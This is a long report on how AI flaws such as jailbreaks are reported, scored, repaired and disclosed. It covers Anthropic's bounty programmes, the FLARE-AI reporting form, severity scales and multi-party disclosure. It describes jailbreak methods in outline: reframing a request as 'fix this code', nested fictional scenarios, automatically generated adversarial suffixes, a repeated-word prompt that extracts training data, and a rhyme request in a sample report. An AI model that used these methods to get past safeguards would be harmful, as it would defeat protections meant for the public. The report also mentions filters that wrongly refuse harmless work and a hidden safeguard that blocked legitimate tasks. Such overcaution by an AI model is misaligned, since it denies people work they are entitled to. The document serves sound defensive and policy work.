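Anthropic's public bug bounty on HackerOne covers its code and infrastructure. Under the program's 7 May 2026 rules, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and pays only the first person to report a flaw. It may dismiss AI-written reports that the sender has not checked. If a report leads Anthropic only to add a security warning to its documentation, it may pay $100. The OLMo panel at DEF CON had earlier resolved a report in a similar way, by editing the model card.

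The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and reports of these go to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists a different address for the same reports. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that this confuses even experienced researchers.

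Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed information about biological threats past the filters on its models. Researchers apply to join, and Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of test questions and free access to a model for testing.

Participants also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic, however, may publish the data they submit. Some secrecy is reasonable because a description of a fixed jailbreak could help someone find a variant or attack another company's model. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how many such jailbreaks Anthropic has received or whether its fixes worked.

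Anthropic has another HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Claude Fable 5, and has published a draft scale for rating them. It opened the programme after a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. The US government had barred foreign access to the model, reportedly over a report that researchers had bypassed the model's refusal to review vulnerable code by asking it to "fix" the code instead. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, told the press that asking the model to fix code was ordinary defensive work, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*.

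### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's programme pays for reports of attacks on the privacy and security of its AI products, including prompt injection and theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Google allows publication, and under a new rule it automatically publishes the highest-paid reports, which goes further than OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

Microsoft also runs an AI bounty, which accepted only some cases of prompt injection in 2024. Longpre and colleagues consulted an expert from Meta while designing FLARE-AI, but their survey of reporting systems did not include Meta's or Microsoft's forms.

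### Reporting to a coordination centre or database

A finder can also report a flaw to an organisation that did not make the model. CERT/CC handles vulnerabilities in any vendor's products, while Mozilla's 0DIN coordinates only reports about AI systems and also runs a bounty. Either is a sensible choice for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

The other main recipients mostly keep records. MITRE ATLAS records attacks on AI systems so that defenders can study the methods. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts ethics and performance failures as well as security failures. The AI Incident Database gathers cases that have already appeared in the news, so it is a poor choice for reporting an unpublished flaw.

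Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, using copies of their forms from July 2025 to January 2026. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had a process for sharing them with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Shares with others |
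|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (older HackerOne form) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
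| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC repository | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is partly out of date because Anthropic has since closed the form in the first row and now takes those reports through its public bounty. The OECD entry describes a proposed framework that some governments use among themselves, so an ordinary finder cannot submit a report through it.

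The table also records what each process provides for, which may differ from what the organisation does. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### What to put in a report

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. The researchers who find flaws wanted a short reporting form and warned that a long one would discourage reporting, but the organisations that receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and send it to the right team.

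Developers particularly wanted to know how the finder had accessed the model. Someone who reports a flaw in "Claude" might have used any of several models, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Each product can have its own instructions and filters, so the same prompt may fail in one and work in another. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the finder to add the rest in a free-text box. A session identifier also helps, because the developer can use it to find the conversation in its logs.

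For an ordinary software vulnerability, Anthropic asks for the type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, a demonstration and any suggested remedy. It also asks whether the finder plans to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that publication plans strongly affect how urgently they treat a report, but of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about these plans.

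Academics objected to a part of the FLARE-AI prototype that asked what had caused the flaw, because someone using a closed model cannot tell whether the training data or a hidden instruction caused it. They also disliked the single severity scale. A chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each of them but a great deal to society, so the final form asks about individual and societal harm separately.

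### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. Reporters answer opening questions about harm and bad intent, and a third question about whether the flaw involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The first two answers determine the type of report. If harm has already occurred, the report describes an incident, or a security incident if a malicious person could be involved. A flaw that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard otherwise. The form then shows only the questions relevant to that type, so someone reporting a hazard does not have to describe an attacker's resources.

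Six fields are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. The identifier need not be a name, because contact details are optional. Longpre and colleagues originally made contact details compulsory, but changed this after hearing that it would deter anonymous reporters. Reporters who want to add detail can fill in up to 30 fields.

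The form then lists suggested recipients. These include the developer if the finder names a particular model, and may include a coordination centre or an incident database, depending on the type of flaw. The finder chooses among them, and the software sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's system. It can also convert the report to the layout that CERT/CC or AVID uses. Finders can instead download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

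The third question exists because possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the person's motive. A finder who saves an image as evidence or attaches it to a report may break the law. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this, although Google had a separate route for illegal content. FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and directs the finder to specialist bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Child-safety experts also suggested letting people send a second report that named the model but left out the prompts and images, so the problem would still be recorded.

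Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps developers handle them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. They asked security researchers to use early versions to report real flaws they had found before. The testers ran into unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. These sessions improved the form, but they involved people who already knew how to report a flaw and had agreed to take part.

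Even with a common form, a finder who wants a bounty from Anthropic still has to report the flaw through HackerOne. FLARE-AI also does not prepare the reports that regulators require. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that sending details of an unrepaired flaw to more organisations increases the risk of a leak.

### A sample report

Suppose a museum's website has a chatbot called GalleryGuide. According to its help page, it will give children hints for a treasure hunt but never the answers. A visitor discovers that it gives the answers if asked to put them in a rhyme. A report of this flaw, using FLARE-AI's required fields and some of the optional ones, might read as follows.

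| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has harm occurred? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | Yes, to cheat in the treasure hunt |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Reporter | "Visitor 17", with an email address for questions |
| System | GalleryGuide 2.1, on the museum's public website |
| Type of flaw | User's wording overrides the operator's instruction |
| Description | The help page says the chatbot never gives treasure-hunt answers. It gives them when a user asks for a rhyme containing them. |
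| Impact | Spoils a game; no injury, loss or privacy breach |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:10 to 14:50 UTC |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new chat and ask for a rhyme that contains all the treasure-hunt answers. |
| Frequency | Answers given in 17 of 20 new chats. When asked plainly, in 0 of 20. |
| Expected behaviour | Decline and offer a hint |
| Evidence | All 40 prompts and replies, with session identifiers |
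| Already public or reported elsewhere? | No |
| Publication plan | After a repair, or in 90 days if there is none |

The visitor's answers make this a vulnerability report, even though an attacker could do nothing worse than win a children's game. The chatbot has broken a policy stated on the help page, so the museum cannot easily dismiss the complaint as a matter of taste.

The 20 plain requests are worth including because they show that asking for a rhyme makes the difference. With 17 successes in 20, the true success rate with a rhyme is probably between 64% and 95%, so the museum's staff should see the failure within a few tries. The visitor does not guess at the cause because the museum is in a better position to find it. The model may have ignored its instruction, or a filter may recognise the answers only in ordinary prose.

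### The reply and the wait to publish

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days. If it decides the vulnerability exists, it tells the finder and takes what it considers appropriate steps to fix it. It also promises its "best efforts" to keep the finder informed, but sets no deadline for a fix.

Finders must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling the public or any third party about a vulnerability. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It refers them to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines, but its own policy sets no date after which they may publish without its agreement.

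Anthropic gives other companies much less time, now 30 days for serious vulnerabilities. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Someone who took an unanswered report about Anthropic to CERT/CC would seem to break the company's rules, because CERT/CC is a third party.

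Flaws in online chatbots arguably deserve different treatment from flaws in programs that people run on their own computers. People who run a vulnerable program can switch it off or install a workaround once they know about the flaw. Customers of an online chatbot can do little except stop using it, so early publication may help attackers more than it helps them. But a chatbot's developer can repair its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install a patch, which should make a short deadline easier to meet. Anthropic justifies its 30-day deadline by saying that other people's models will increasingly find the same bugs, and those models can also look for bugs in Anthropic's products.

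Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its disclosure policy asks them to send a separate report to each company affected.

### Legal risks and safe harbours

Testing a model can break its developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. The developer can then close the tester's account. The example report that accompanies FLARE-AI describes a researcher who recovered part of an OpenAI model's weights by sending it ordinary queries, which the report notes may have violated OpenAI's terms. Longpre and colleagues renamed the form's "Policy violations" field "Potential policy violations" because the original label made reporters appear to admit wrongdoing.

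American law creates further risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets some companies harmed by such access sue. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and someone testing a chatbot for racial bias cannot be sure the work counts as security research.

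A tester who bypasses a technical lock may violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office has allowed exemptions for security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. In 2024 the office recommended against a separate exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI.

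A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish people who research and report in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy. The researcher must do no more than is needed to prove the vulnerability, keep no data, and leave other people's accounts and Anthropic's employees alone. A researcher who demands payment for reporting a flaw also loses the protection.

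Anthropic's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws, so the promise offers little reassurance to someone worried that the test itself might be illegal. People living in countries under US sanctions do not qualify. The promise does not mention account closures, and no developer's promise can bind a prosecutor or another company.

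The protection is least certain for people who test models. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers weaknesses in its websites and other systems but excludes adversarial testing of its models. The same policy invites people to email jailbreaks to the company. Someone who does so cannot easily tell whether the safe harbour covers the testing that produced the report. Researchers accepted into the model safety bounty are better off because Anthropic has authorised their tests.

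In July 2024, OpenAI's Bugcrowd page explicitly offered safe harbour to researchers who studied model issues and followed the company's policy. However, OpenAI directed reports of these issues to a feedback form and did not pay for them.

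## Ranking and repairing a reported flaw

When a report reaches the right team, someone has to reproduce the failure, decide how urgent it is and choose a repair. Longpre and colleagues say the report should give the finder's location as well as the model and product, because the laws that apply may depend on the location. Ranking a flaw is often harder than reproducing it, because the software industry's usual scale fits many AI flaws poorly.

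### What CVSS leaves out

CVSS works for an AI product when the attacker is after data, as when someone tricks an email assistant into forwarding a user's inbox. It works badly for jailbreaks because it measures harm as lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the company's servers still run normally and have leaked no data. Any harm falls on people who may never have used the chatbot.

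One can still fill in the CVSS form for a jailbreak. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used three language models to assess eight jailbreaks, which scored from 5.4 (medium) to 8.2 (high). All eight attacks worked over a network, needed no click from a victim and did not affect availability. The scores therefore depended largely on how much "integrity" a chatbot loses when it says something forbidden, and the three models disagreed about the technical impact. For three of the jailbreaks, the published scores do not match the published form answers. The standard formula gives 5.8 instead of 7.2 for two of them and 3.7 instead of 5.4 for the third.

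Suppose two people report jailbreaks of the same chatbot. One works once in 50 attempts, and only on a question that any chemistry textbook answers. The other works nine times in ten on almost any question about chemical weapons. CVSS has no field for the success rate, the range of requests affected or what the answer adds to public sources. It does rate the effort an attack takes, but version 3 allows only "low" or "high" complexity.

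The basic score also ignores how many people use the product, even though a flaw in a hosted model may affect every company that builds on it. In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), the threat from a malicious insider likewise gets the same severity whether a company runs the model on its own machines or on someone else's.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's severity ratings to AI. The ratings depend mainly on what the attacker gains, though staff also consider how easy the attack is. These are some of the results in Microsoft's table:

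| Reported flaw | Severity |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make an assistant send out another user's data, with no click from the victim | Critical |
| The same, but the victim has to click something | Important |
| An attacker builds a working copy of a confidential model by querying it | Critical |
| Poisoned training data affects only the attacker's own results | Low |
| An attacker changes what the model says, with no other effect | Content-related issue |
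| A user extracts the model's hidden instructions | Not in scope |

Engineers can check most of these outcomes, so they should usually agree on the rating. The drawback is that the fifth row would include both a rude poem and instructions for a nerve agent. Microsoft assesses content separately, under its principles for responsible AI, and the table does not rank it.

### Scales for jailbreaks

Mozilla's 0DIN has a formula for ranking jailbreaks. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

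10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of tested vendors affected, M is the share of tested models, R is the share of subjects on which the technique works, and F is the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. 0DIN uses this score to sort hundreds of submissions a month.

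The formula suits an organisation that coordinates between companies, but it could mislead a single developer. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on one of five vendors and two of ten models, scores 6.8. This is lower than the first example's score, although the affected developer has more to worry about. The formula also has no separate term for how much the answers add to public sources.

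Staff using Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers only help with cyberattacks, first score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, they stop and classify the report as informational. Otherwise they add scores for the range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if the flaw will take a long time to repair or becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

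In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

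Two hypothetical reports show how it works. In report A, a widely shared prompt gets a model to help knock one website offline, a service criminals already offer. In report B, a technique that only a well-funded team could find gets a model to discover vulnerabilities and write malware as if it had no safeguards, although an expert has to guide it throughout.

| Score from 0 to 3 | Report A | Report B |
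|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |

Adding up the scores would give both reports six points. The Forum avoids this tie by using capability gain to set both a maximum and a minimum for the final rating. Report A adds nothing to what attackers already have, so the developer handles it under its ordinary platform rules. Report B keeps a high rating even though few people could find or use the technique.

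Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The moving baseline is sensible here, but if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models are rated less severe, even though attackers have more help than before.

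### Who assigns the score

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on a severity rating. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) compared Fable 5 with less capable models to measure the capability gain. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested produced the same demonstration, so by Anthropic's account the gain was close to zero.

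By then the US government had restricted access to the model. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the jailbreak's severity was still contested two weeks after the order. He wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to reproduce such jailbreaks and rank them. His criteria resemble Anthropic's but include "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also while an agent carries out a long task.

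Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good test that others could repeat. But a developer has an interest in giving a flaw in its own product a low score, and CAISI would have less to lose from a high one.

### The available repairs

The quickest repair is often to suspend the account that sent the harmful requests. This takes minutes, but the person may open another account, and everyone else can still exploit the flaw. Suspending the account matters more when someone misuses special access. According to Anthropic's report on its safeguards, the company lets some vetted users work without certain filters, so it pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials.

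A developer can also quickly change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. But the model may not follow them. At DEF CON, for example, OLMo could fail to follow an instruction from WildGuard to refuse.

Filters, also called classifiers, are more reliable. They are smaller models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic reported that its first generation of filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A developer can train a new filter without changing the main model. Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 by 30 June 2026, 18 days after the government's order, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the main model keeps the underlying ability, so anyone who gets past the filter can still use it.

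Retraining makes the model itself less likely to comply with requests it should refuse. It usually takes longer because the developer has to repeat its tests on the new version, and it can change behaviour unrelated to the report. It also does not remove the problem completely. As CNAS explains, training gives a model only an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Better data can make this boundary more accurate but not exact.

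Withdrawing a hosted model stops all use of it at once, including harmless use. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. It restored access 19 days later. Anthropic now promises to start preliminary repairs as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

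### What a filter costs

If a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day and a new filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of them, it refuses 50,000 harmless requests a day. Someone who sends 20 such requests a day would have one refused about every ten days.

Suppose the chatbot also receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and the filter stops 95% of them. Of the 50,950 requests it refuses, only 950 are harmful, or less than 2%. A developer might accept refusing so many harmless requests if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but it would be hard to justify if they were only rude poems.

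The errors also mainly affect people whose work resembles the misuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that it expected to block many legitimate requests, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. To reduce the effect on legitimate users, Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, according to its account of the biology safeguards. The new cybersecurity filter also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

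Users can only complain about a wrong refusal if they know it happened. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that restricted work on developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after complaints and made the safeguard visible, but warned of more false positives while it refined its filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which makes excessive caution easier to see.

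### Whether repairs last

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a patch removes the defect. That assumption still holds when the developer can repair the software around a model. For example, if an email assistant cannot send anything without its user's approval, hidden instructions cannot make it forward an inbox on its own, however they are worded. Developers can rarely fix jailbreaks this way. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

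Paid and other outside testing has produced some encouraging results. CNAS reported that by January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although narrower ones still worked. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger, automated way to search for jailbreaks. In April it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it presumably considered the institute's jailbreak narrower.

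Old techniques can also keep working on new models. The research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest but none in the two strongest, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes what appears to be the same research and says the attacks combined simple, publicly available techniques. Developers of the weaker models could have tested for these techniques before release. The results for the stronger models show that a developer can block a known set of attacks, at least for a time.

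Even good safeguards usually reduce the success rate of attacks without bringing it to zero. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can try more than once, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

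These tests measure a model's safeguards as a whole and do not track individual reports across versions, so they cannot show how often a repaired flaw returns. Developers could calculate that rate from their bounty programmes, but under the secrecy terms of Anthropic's programme, only the company could release its figure.

### Checking a repair and closing the report

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organisations track and rank each finding, repair the flaw, and check that the repair has not caused new problems. For a model flaw, repeating the finder's example once is not enough to check the repair.

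Take GalleryGuide, the invented museum chatbot that gave away treasure-hunt answers in 17 of 20 chats. After a repair, the museum's staff try the same request in 20 new chats and get no answers. This is a clear improvement, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the upper limit p at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is roughly 3/n. The staff would need about 300 clean attempts to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

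They should also test wordings that they did not use to develop the repair. A filter trained on the finder's examples will probably catch those examples, even if it misses similar requests. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from those tests.

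Checking for wrong refusals takes large samples too. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, about 37% of samples of 200 would contain none. A developer that tested only 200 could easily miss a problem that affects 50,000 requests a day. The sample should include plenty of requests from people likely to trigger the filter by accident, such as biologists or security engineers.

A developer can reasonably close a report once the original request and its variants fail at a rate the developer chose before testing, wrong refusals are tolerable, and the repair is running in every affected product. The developer should tell the finder the rate it achieved and let them try again. It should also rerun the examples on each new version, as Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposes, and reopen the report if the flaw returns.

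Developers will close some reports without a repair because the jailbreak gives people nothing they couldn't get from existing tools. The developer should record that reason and test the technique again on its next model, because the same jailbreak could unlock something much more dangerous in a more capable model.

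## Warning other developers and publishing a flaw

A developer that fixes a jailbreak flaw in its own model does not protect users of other companies' models. Different companies train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so a technique that works on one model may work on several. Researchers call such a flaw transferable. Someone has to decide which other developers to tell about it and when, if ever, to tell the public.

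### A jailbreak that worked on several models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues on 27 July 2023, described a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. They added a string of arbitrary text to a harmful request and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A program then tried many small changes to the string, kept one that made this opening more likely, and repeated this hundreds of times.

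The program needs access to a model's internal calculations, so the team ran it on Vicuna, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). Some of the resulting strings also worked on commercial chatbots. By trying several strings, the team got answers to 66% of its harmful requests from Google's PaLM 2, but to only 2.1% from Anthropic's Claude 2.

The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the paper and the code. The companies could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the code could generate new ones. The team argued that similar methods had appeared before and that any determined group could have discovered this one.

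Finders often don't know where to report a transferable flaw. Longpre and colleagues say that AI researchers have repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that affect several developers. The researchers usually had to fill in several different forms. Few of them knew about coordination centres such as CERT/CC, and many people simply post jailbreaks on social media.

### Multi-party disclosure in software

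Software developers have dealt with flaws shared by many vendors' products for decades. In early 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The weakness was in the system's design, so it affected products from Microsoft, Cisco and many other vendors. An attacker could get a false address accepted by guessing a number with 65,536 possible values, and Kaminsky had found a way to keep guessing until one guess was right.

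Engineers from several vendors met at Microsoft on 31 March and released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the attack at a conference in August and asked other researchers not to speculate before then. One of them worked out the attack anyway, and a security firm accidentally published a confirmation on 21 July.

The patches made a successful guess far less likely by having the software vary a second number as well, but they did not remove the weakness. Kaminsky's case is therefore a better precedent for jailbreaks than Heartbleed, which a few lines of code eliminated.

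When a flaw affects several vendors, CERT/CC identifies them, gives them the same information and tries to agree on a publication date. By default it publishes 45 days after the first report, even if some vendors have no patch. Its staff, the finder and the vendors can discuss the case on a web platform called VINCE.

In 2022 Allen Householder of CERT/CC proposed Vultron, a protocol that would let different organisations' systems exchange and track such cases. It follows each participant's progress with the report, the status of any embargo, and the state of the vulnerability. Six yes-or-no questions describe that last part:

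- Does the vendor know about the vulnerability?
- Is a fix ready?
- Have users installed it?
- Does the public know about the vulnerability?
- Is attack code public?
- Has anyone seen an attack?

The six questions give 32 possible states instead of 64, because a vendor cannot have a fix ready for a vulnerability it doesn't know about, and users cannot install a fix that isn't ready. These constraints leave four possible sets of answers to the first three questions, and the other three have eight.

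Under Vultron's embargo rules, participants should not start an embargo if the vulnerability is already public or under attack, and newcomers have to accept an existing embargo before they receive the details. If participants propose different lengths, they should adopt the shortest and negotiate an extension while that embargo runs, so that a disagreement doesn't leave them without one.

Most of Vultron would work for AI flaws, but its yes-or-no questions about fixes would need changing. A jailbreak's success rate may fall from 90% to 3% on one model and stay at 90% on another. An AI version should record the measured rate for each model instead.

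Adding participants also makes secrecy harder. If each of *n* participants independently has a probability *q* of leaking, the embargo holds with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2%, a figure invented for illustration, an embargo among five developers holds about 90% of the time, but one among 50 companies holds about 36% of the time. A coordinator might therefore tell the main developers first and the many companies that build on their models later.

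### Who coordinates AI flaws

CERT/CC already handles some transferable jailbreaks. In April 2025 it published a note on two that worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it. The note described the methods in general terms and reported that vendors had changed their services.

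In their 2025 paper, Longpre and colleagues call for infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect, and envisage a disclosure coordination centre for AI. No dedicated centre appears to have opened by late 2026, though CERT/CC does part of the job. The FLARE-AI form can send one report to several recipients, but someone would still have to negotiate any embargo and pursue developers that ignore the report.

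Companies in the Frontier Model Forum can also warn each other through the Forum, which announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Little is public about what they have shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others. The agreement does not include developers outside the Forum, such as the Chinese companies behind many leading open-weight models.

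The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Companies in other industries use such centres to warn each other about attacks, and American banks have had one since 1999. The AI centre does not appear to have handled any reports by late 2026.

The government did launch a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, but it deals with vulnerabilities that AI models find in ordinary software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists Gold Eagle's managers as the Treasury, the Defense Department (which it calls the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participation is voluntary.

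ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the part that CISA later put into service, which checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for each report that meets the rules. A White House official told CNN that government and industry engineers would also prioritise and fix vulnerabilities (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

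Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive reports. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Neither article mentions jailbreaks, so a finder with a transferable jailbreak would still do better to contact CERT/CC.

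### When to publish

Academic researchers have sometimes applied the software industry's 90-day deadline to models. On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, could stop and print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. They also shared their findings with the makers of the other models they had studied, although this attack seemed to work only on ChatGPT.

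After publication, users noticed that ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as possible violations of its rules. The researchers had warned that blocking one attack is different from fixing the underlying vulnerability, the model's memorisation of the text.

A fixed deadline lets finders publish a flaw even when the developer would rather say nothing. It is especially useful when several developers' systems share the flaw, because otherwise the slowest developer can delay the warning to everyone's customers.

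The main objection to a publication deadline is that a jailbreak may still work when the deadline arrives, so publishing it would spread a method that the developer cannot fully block. A developer rushing to meet the deadline may also add a filter that recognises only the finder's wording. Publication lets other people discover that the repair is inadequate, but attackers can discover this too.

A finder can instead publish a warning without the working prompt. The finder would name the affected models, state how often the prompt works and describe the possible harm. A company whose email assistant is vulnerable could then disconnect it from the inbox until the developer fixes the flaw. Such a warning gives customers most of the information they need and still puts some pressure on the developer.

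Leaving out the prompt prevents outsiders from checking the claim, and a short description may reveal the method anyway. Kaminsky's attack stayed secret for less than two weeks once other researchers knew where to look. With a simple jailbreak, a one-sentence summary may be enough to reveal the method. An independent laboratory could check the claim by testing the full prompt and publishing its results, but there is no general way to keep a description from revealing the method.

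The case for longer secrecy is strongest for a universal jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. Very few people need to see the prompt to protect themselves, and a single misuse could do irreversible damage. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is public, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating.

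That is a fair way to measure immediate danger, but a developer could also use it to argue against publishing almost anything. That argument depends on other people not finding the technique, and automated tools now search for jailbreaks too. If a reporter withholds a jailbreak from other developers as well as the public, those developers' users stay exposed without knowing it.

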